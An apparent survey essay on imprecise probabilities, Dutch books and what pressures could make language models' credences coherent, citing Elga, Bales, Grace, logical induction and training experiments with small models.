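Walley's cautious agent can't be led into a sure loss, but it may turn down a sure gain. In *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) imagines someone whose credence in rain ranges from 10% to 80% and who cares only about money. She knows she will be offered two bets, one right after the other, and that her opinion about rain won't change in between.

| | Rain | No rain |
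|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −$10 | +$15 |
| Bet B | +$15 | −$10 |
| Both bets | +$5 | +$5 |

Someone with a precise credence would always accept at least one bet, since A is favourable when rain is less than 60% likely and B is favourable when it is more than 40% likely. But for the woman with the range, each bet is favourable at some of her credences and unfavourable at others. If she may therefore refuse either bet, she may refuse both and pass up a certain $5. Elga considers that plainly irrational and argues that no rule for choosing with ranges satisfactorily solves the problem.

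She could evaluate every bet at the midpoint of her range, 45%, and so accept both. Elga objects that she would then pay exactly $45 for a ticket worth $100 if it rains, and that evidence too vague to support a precise credence is also too vague to support a precise price. Alternatively, her range might narrow whenever she acts, so that refusing bet A raises its lower limit to 60% and she accepts bet B. But then putting on a raincoat would make her more confident of rain, even though what she wears is not evidence about the weather.

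She might also plan to accept bet B if she refuses bet A, or follow a rule against refusing both. Elga rejects these proposals by comparing her with someone who has the same opinion about rain but has never heard of bet A. Bet B has the same consequences for both of them, and they care about the same things, so he thinks rationality can't require one to accept it and leave the other free to refuse. Gustafsson made a similar point about options the collector had already given up. One can give Elga the same reply, that an agent can still use such a rule to break ties.

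Several philosophers have replied to Elga, including Chandler in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that someone with imprecise credences can make reasonable series of choices. One reply uses the maximin rule, which judges each option by its lowest expected value over the whole range. If the woman has accepted bet A, she would also accept bet B, because the two together guarantee her $5, while the expected value of A alone could be as low as −$5 (at 80%). If she has refused A, she would refuse B too, because its expected value could be as low as −$7.50 (at 10%). She can foresee this, so her decision about A is a choice between a certain $5 and nothing, and she accepts both bets.

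In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga (2012) conceded that his argument does not refute this rule, but noted that the rule sometimes requires an agent to pay to avoid learning something relevant.

Mahtani responds more generally that the maximin reply works only if the woman can predict what she will do about bet B, and people with imprecise credences tend to bet unpredictably. Suppose a bookmaker offers someone two bets on rain at ten o'clock, at 50 and 51 cents, and she accepts both on a whim. The betting slips then blow away, and when he offers her the same bets five minutes later, she may well refuse both. Mahtani argues that any account of imprecise credences should allow for this behaviour and still explain why nobody sensible would refuse both of Elga's bets. She thinks the planning rule and the rule against refusing both might succeed, if their defenders can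 answer Elga. She also finds Elga's own view hard to accept, because if rational people always had precise credences and bet accordingly, nearly everyone would be irrational in the ordinary sense of the word.

For a language model, the outcome depends on what information each session has. Suppose one session receives bet A and another receives bet B, and they share no record. A session that follows the maximin rule compares its own bet with doing nothing. Each bet on its own could be worth less than nothing, so both sessions refuse and the user misses out on the $5. The planning rule fails too, because the session with bet B has no record of whether anyone has refused bet A.

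The midpoint rule needs no memory, since each session would use 45% and accept its bet. But if separate sessions applied the rule to the three job candidates, with no idea who would be chosen, the range for each candidate might be 0 to 100%, and each session would pay up to 50 cents for its bet. Together they could spend $1.50 to receive $1. To rule out such a loss, all the sessions would have to take their prices from a single coherent set of credences, and the model would then bet as though it had no ranges.

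## What could push such a system towards coherence

When separate sessions spend $1.50 on three bets that together return $1, their user loses 50 cents, but the sessions come no closer to sharing one set of prices. Showing that incoherence is costly therefore doesn't show that a system will become more coherent. The loss can have that effect only through a coherence pressure, meaning a process that connects the loss to whatever produces the prices.

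### From a loss to a different answer

Suppose the seller who priced a parcel's arrival and its non-arrival at 40 cents each is a language model with fixed weights. Every day a bookmaker opens two new conversations, describes that day's parcel in the same words, and buys both bets. After 1,000 days the model's owner has lost $200. The weights and the text have not changed, so the probability of each answer has not changed either, and the owner can expect to lose another 20 cents the next day. A more capable model whose two prices also added up to 80 cents would keep losing money in the same way, because the losses would not change its weights or appear in its text.

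Training can change the weights, but only according to what the developer scores. *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) observes that the usual methods mostly score a model's output on each input separately. This can still produce coherence indirectly. If half of all parcels arrive on time and the developer trains the model on the outcomes, both prices should move towards 50 cents and the sure loss should disappear, even though the developer never scored the two answers together. Questions that nobody can settle yet, such as next decade's stock returns, have no outcomes to train on, so the developer would have to penalize the mismatch between the answers directly.

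Developers and buyers can also choose the existing model that loses least, but they have to notice the losses and care about them more than differences in speed or price. A trading firm that chooses the most accurate forecaster might get a more coherent model without measuring coherence, because the models that Andrews and Sarkar found more coherent also tended to forecast more accurately.

Lasting memory affects later sessions through the text they read. After a loss, the software could save a note that the prices of a claim and its negation must add up to $1. A session that reads this note but is asked only about non-arrival can work out both prices, get 40 cents for each, and scale them up to 50 cents. If the session asked about arrival starts from the same unscaled prices and does the same, the two answers will add up to $1.

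Reasoning within one context can remove a Dutch book before anyone loses money, as when GPT-OSS-120B listed all 14 probabilities in a single reply. But this requires the related questions to come up together, and the correction lasts only while the text stays in the context.

### Will advanced AI avoid exploitation?

Some writers on AI safety, including Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky, have argued that advanced AI systems will come close to maximizing expected utility whatever their designers intend. The philosopher Adam Bales examines a version of this argument in "Will AI avoid exploitation?" (2025). The argument runs as follows. Other parties can exploit an agent that violates the axioms of expected utility theory. Developers will work hard to make advanced AI competent, and exploitable agents are less competent, so advanced AI will not be exploitable. It will therefore satisfy the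 axioms and, by a representation theorem, behave as if it maximized expected utility.

Bales denies that every violation allows a sure loss. Thornley had already denied this for violations of completeness in *There are no coherence theorems*, and Bales also denies it for continuity. An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some disaster, and also pay a penny to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk of it. That may be foolish, but the agent reduces its risk each time it pays, so it doesn't suffer a sure loss.

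He also doubts that competence requires immunity to exploitation. Suppose a company's board consists of Alice, Bob and Carol. Alice and Bob prefer plan X to plan Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Each director can have a consistent ranking, yet by majority vote the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Companies face fierce competition and still vote, presumably because such cycles rarely do them much harm or because the benefits of voting outweigh the harm.

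An exploiter has to know the agent's preferences, want to take advantage of them, and have something suitable to trade. If such exploiters are rare, the agent will rarely lose anything this way. Coherence also protects an agent only from traps that rely on the structure of its preferences, not from lies, threats or better-informed traders. The agent could instead put the effort of becoming fully coherent into learning to understand the stock market. Bales adds that an AI system might not want a coherent successor. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a successor with transitive preferences has to drop one of these preferences. A successor that preferred A to C would spend resources to replace C with A, which the original system would consider a change for the worse.

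The scarcity of exploiters is less reassuring for a language model than for a company, because anyone with access to a model can ask it thousands of questions in advance and use a linear program to find the best bets. The bettor still needs someone to let the model trade at its own prices, though, and a model's answers are usually not offers to trade.

Katja Grace lists four conditions for losses from incoherence to make an agent change itself, in AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021). The agent must be able to detect the incoherence, stand to lose enough to make fixing it a priority, want to become coherent because of the loss, and be able to alter its own preferences. An agent may not want to become coherent. Mr. S., for example, wanted every trade he made, so he could conclude that the trades were worth what he paid. A prompted language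 model has particular trouble detecting incoherence and altering its preferences, because its context doesn't include its answers from other sessions and it can't change its own weights. Its developers can do both. But Grace notes that developers may simply want the system's preferences to match theirs, and coherence may add little to that motive. She concludes that there is generally some pressure towards coherence, but it may be so weak that it often makes no difference.

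Even strong pressure may not determine how the agent becomes coherent. The parcel seller can escape the sure loss by pricing the two bets at 50 and 50 cents, at 40 and 60, or at 0 and 100. Grace expects reforms to be conservative. For example, she thinks someone who is indifferent to buying a red ball at any price from 10 to 15 blue ones is more likely to settle on 12 than to develop an unrelated desire, such as to ride a dolphin. She also expects coherent agents to pursue their goals more forcefully, as a company does once it stops cycling through three chief executives with different plans. This is plausible for an agent that deliberately makes its preferences coherent. Training involves no such deliberation, and in one experiment described below, some models escaped their Dutch books by answering 50% to everything.

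Bales ends with the weaker claim that advanced AI will come closer to maximizing expected utility than it otherwise would, especially in situations it often encounters or where exploitation is a serious risk. That is about as much as the argument supports. We can also predict little about the system's behavior from this claim unless we know something about its utility function, since even Shah's twitching robot maximizes one.

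### A market that corrects itself

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives a precise model of pressure towards coherence on an agent with limited computing power. The probability axioms are too demanding for such an agent. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2, so a coherent agent must be at least as confident about the digit as about the sum, even if it has never calculated the digit.

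"Logical Induction" represents the agent's credences as prices in a market that changes once a day. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A slow deductive process adds proved theorems to a list. A trader is a rule that uses the prices so far to determine what to buy and sell. It is efficient if its computing time on day n grows no faster than some power of n.

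To value a trader's holdings on day n, consider every way of assigning truth and falsity to the sentences that fits the theorems proved by then. Each assignment W gives a value

W(T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ),

where Tᵢ stands for the shares and cash from the trades on day i. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days and all permitted assignments, never fall below some fixed amount but have no upper limit. A market that no efficient trader exploits is a logical inductor.

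For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem joins the list on day 100, the trader never has more than about $50 at risk. After that, every share is certain to be worth $1, so the trader's profit grows by 50 cents a day without end, which the criterion forbids. If the market had raised the price to $1 on day 10,000, the trader's profit would have stopped at about $5,000, which the criterion allows because the market's loss is finite.

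Prices therefore don't have to be coherent on any particular day. In the market that Garrabrant and colleagues construct, only finitely many sentences have a price above zero at any time, so infinitely many theorems have a price of zero. But prices do become coherent in the long run. If a price kept moving between 40 and 60 cents, as it does for the agent that quotes at random, a trader could buy low and sell high forever, so each price must settle down. The settled prices of two mutually exclusive claims must also add up to the price of "one or the other", because otherwise a trader could profit from the difference every day.

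The market can also price claims correctly before they are proved. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. For every large enough n, the market will price the claim that the program's nth output is 0, 1 or 2 close to $1 by day n, even if running the program that far would take centuries. Levine suggests that such prices could help one AI program judge whether another will cooperate before the first can prove that the other will.

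Arbital's *Existence Proof of Logical Inductor* outlines an algorithm that looks each day for prices at which one large trader, built out of many smaller ones, would make almost no trades. Such prices exist only if traders respond gradually to them. For example, a sentence might be true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. A trader that bought it below 50 cents and sold it at 50 or above would trade at every price, but one that shifted gradually from buying to selling would do neither at some price in between. *Markets are Universal for Logical Induction* shows conversely that any prices that satisfy the logical induction criterion could have come from a market containing all the efficient traders.

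A fixed language model is more like the market stuck at 50 cents than like the logical inductor, which keeps a record of its past prices, receives new theorems and has more computing time each day. The parcel seller has none of these, so after n days it has lost 20n cents, and the bookmaker has risked nothing. A series of retrained models would be closer to the inductor if each release's losses were used to train the next. Even then, the theory offers no timetable, because the guarantees that Garrabrant and colleagues prove mostly concern the limit, with poor bounds on how fast the prices approach it. They also describe their algorithm as impractical.

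### Small books and large ones

Full coherence is out of reach for a practical agent partly because the number of possible outcomes can double with each new claim. Ten unrelated claims have 1,024 combinations of true and false, and 50 have more than a million billion. An agent can often check coherence without listing every combination, but probably not always. Suppose it is certain of every claim on a long list, each of the form "A or B or not-C". Its credences are coherent exactly when some combination of true and false makes every claim on the list true. Checking whether such a combination exists is the satisfiability problem, the standard example of an NP-complete problem.

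Dragonevskiy therefore grades coherence by the size of the books it rules out. A trader of level k may combine at most k claims, linked by a known rule. The trader needs two claims to exploit a negation or a paraphrase, and three to exploit "A and B" or a chain such as "higher than". A thousand claims contain 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. That is a lot of checks, but each is small, and for a fixed k the number of groups grows only as a power of the number of claims.

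An agent that is safe from small books may still lose to larger ones. With the three job candidates at 50 cents each, any two prices are coherent, since they add up to $1 and only one candidate can get the job, but all three add up to $1.50. With eleven candidates at 10 cents each, any ten prices are coherent, but all eleven together allow a book. The profit per dollar staked is only 0.009 with eleven candidates, compared with 0.167 with three. In this pattern at least, the larger the books an agent is safe from, the less it can lose per dollar staked.

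Small checks also put a limit on how quickly errors build up in an argument. For a valid inference, the doubt about the conclusion should not exceed the total doubt about the premises. Suppose an agent starts from a claim with a credence of 0.99 and takes ten steps. Each step uses one further premise that it also believes to degree 0.99, and at each step it exceeds the permitted doubt by at most 0.005. Its doubt about the final conclusion can be no more than

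0.01 + 10 × (0.01 + 0.005) = 0.16,

so its credence must be at least 0.84.

### Training against a bettor

Dragonevskiy tested whether training can provide the missing pressure towards coherence. The test used Qwen2.5-1.5B, one of the small models whose prices differed between a Russian and an English format. One version was trained for 1,000 steps on questions about real facts. Another was trained on the same questions with an added penalty equal to the largest profit available from a two-claim book, either on a claim and its negation or on one claim in two formats. Each version was trained four times with different random seeds.

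On new claims, the median negation profit was 0.003 with the penalty and 0.331 without it. But half the runs with the penalty collapsed. They lost accuracy in becoming coherent, and their answers to questions that required chaining two comparisons were no better than chance. Some collapsed runs answered 50% to everything, while others gave extreme answers that were consistent with one another but unrelated to the facts, and a bettor using logic alone can't exploit either pattern.

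A second experiment, with ten runs, added a penalty of 0.5(p − t)², where p is the model's probability for a claim whose truth is known, and t is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A later experiment kept this penalty but left out the bettor, to separate their effects. The table shows profit per unit staked, averaged across runs.

| Training | Claim and negation (median) | Same claim in two formats (mean) |
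|---|---|---|
| None | 0.237 | 0.097 |
| Facts only | 0.282 | 0.116 |
| Facts and truth penalty | 0.118 | 0.137 |
| Facts, truth penalty and bettor | 0.0015 | 0.041 |

Eight of the ten runs with both penalties passed the test for collapse, and accuracy on new facts was 84.8%, compared with 83.2% for training on facts only. The truth penalty accounts for some of the improvement on negations but did not narrow the gap between formats. That gap narrowed only when training compared answers across formats, as one would expect from the theorem about disagreeing authors. Training on facts alone did not make the model more coherent in either respect, so the indirect pressure from accuracy is unreliable.

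Training against pairs also reduced the profit from chains of comparisons, which need three claims, although the theory predicted improvement on new pairs but not on triples. That profit fell to 0.0015, compared with 0.0036 before training and 0.020 after training on facts only. In another variant, a small network had to pick out four real books from four decoys, such as a claim and the negation of something unrelated. By the end it placed 75% of its stakes on real books, up from about half, and the model it trained was as coherent as before. The method also worked on Phi-3.5, a model from a different family. When the negation used a phrase that was not in the training, the median profit against Phi-3.5 was 0.0052, compared with 0.126 against a version trained without the bettor.

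These are small models, and the test questions came from the same templates as the training questions, so it is unclear how far the gains would extend to ordinary conversation. Training also removed almost all the negation profit from the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen, but one of its four runs collapsed. Before training, some of that model's apparent coherence came from extreme confidence, which it showed even on questions about invented objects. But confidence doesn't always come with coherence. In *Beyond Calibration*, the average gap between 1 and the sum of Qwen3.8-27B's probabilities for a label and its negation was 0.272 where the model was most confident and 0.296 where it was least confident.

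One could instead correct the answers afterwards. If a model gives a claim a probability of 0.9 in one format and 0.3 in another, software can replace both with 0.6. Replacing incoherent probabilities with the nearest coherent ones, by squared distance, improves the Brier score whichever claims are true. But it can lower accuracy. If the claim in this example is false, the correction moves the 0.3 answer to the wrong side of 50%. When Dragonevskiy applied a correction of this kind to the untrained model, accuracy rose from 52.7% to 61.2% on negation pairs and fell from 50.0% to 46.8% on pairs of formats.

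Alina Chadwick, Anson Kahng and Jens Kipper examined both Dutch books and money pumps in a 2025 paper subtitled "Rectifying vulnerabilities in LLMs through rationality". According to Andrews, they constructed books and pumps that directly exploit models' incoherent probabilities and intransitive preferences. Andrews takes this, along with the benefits of extra reasoning, as evidence that such violations matter and that developers can address them.

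Work from 2026 treats consistency more broadly. *Position* proposes adding a term to the training objective that rewards answers for agreeing across inputs, with a weight λ that sets how much the developer will sacrifice for this agreement. Kim and colleagues trained models to make their early predictions about a repeated question match their later ones. They prove that if the remaining mismatch is small enough, the predictions roughly satisfy the martingale property, and that under standard assumptions this carries over to new questions of the same kind. *Self-CTRL* (2026) rewards a model when its description of its own behaviour predicts what it does. If a model's stated rule implies that it will refuse a request but it complies, training may make it refuse or state a looser rule. The reward is the same in both cases, so a developer who prefers one needs another way to influence the result.

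### Does coherence grow with capability?

If general improvements to models also made the models coherent, developers would not need to train for coherence directly. The evidence is mixed. Mazeika and colleagues found fewer cycles in the preferences of larger models, but in tests by Ajayi and colleagues, the largest GPT-5.4 model did worse than the mid-sized one. Among the seven frontier models in *Latent Coherence*, the least coherent had gaps about 4.5 times as large as those of the most coherent.

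Language models seem to follow some coherence rules much more easily than others. *OptimismBench* (2026) tested five models on the conjunction rule, which says that "A and B" can't be more probable than A. In English, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 never broke it, and the worst model broke it 10% of the time. But when probabilities should have moved steadily in one direction as a condition grew stronger, all five models reversed direction in 28% to 33% of cases. The conjunction rule is a famous textbook example, so the models may have learned it specifically.

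Larger models can even do worse. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) compared the probabilities of specific facts with those of the broader statements they imply, as "the car is crimson" implies "the car is red". Smaller models were more likely to give the broader statement the higher probability, as logic requires. The paper warns that this doesn't mean larger models reason worse overall. A better score can also mislead. In *Coherence Under Commitment* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter Llama model broke the negation rule less often than a 1-billion-parameter one, but only because it more often committed to neither side. The measure allowed a model to give a low probability to both a claim and its negation, but a bettor could then buy both bets for less than $1 in total and collect $1.

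Further training after a model has learned to predict text may also introduce incoherence. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) tested ten versions of Llama 2 and 3 on choices designed for human experiments. The models' preferences were mostly transitive, and only versions further trained to chat or follow instructions violated transitivity.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion about scale, but they meant something else by incoherence. They asked models the same question at least 30 times and divided the error into two parts:

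error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the average answer is from the truth, and variance is how much the answers scatter around that average. "Error-incoherence" is the variance divided by the error. It is 0 if a model always makes the same mistakes and 1 if its mistakes are entirely inconsistent.

An agent that always gives 0.4 to a claim and 0.4 to its negation scores 0 on this measure, although anyone can make a sure 20 cents from it. An agent that gives 0.4 and 0.6 in half of its sessions and 0.6 and 0.4 in the rest is coherent within every session, but its answers vary between sessions.

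In the study's experiments with models from 2025, error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning, even among answers to the same question. For the Qwen3 models, with up to 32 billion parameters, error-incoherence fell with model size on easy questions and tended to rise on the hardest, though that trend was noisy. In another test, small transformers learned to imitate a program that minimizes a simple function step by step. Larger ones came closer to the right target on average, but their scatter shrank more slowly.

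A rise in variance's share of a model's error doesn't necessarily mean a bettor can make more money. Suppose a claim is true and a model gives it 0.9 half the time and 0.5 half the time. The squared bias is 0.09 and the variance is 0.04, so the error-incoherence is 0.31. A better model that gives 0.98 half the time and 0.82 half the time has much less bias and variance, but its error-incoherence is 0.39. A bettor who buys at the low price and sells at the high one makes 40 cents from the first model and only 16 from the second. Hägele and colleagues have good evidence that the remaining errors of larger models can be more erratic, which matters for predicting accidents, but their measure doesn't show that larger models are easier to exploit.

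They also reduced the scatter by averaging up to 32 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. They point out that this is impractical for an agent acting in the world, which usually can't undo one attempt and try again. A model that only quotes prices could average several answers before each quote, and its prices would then vary less from one session to the next. But averaging can't close a gap that appears in every repeat, as most of GPT-OSS-120B's did.
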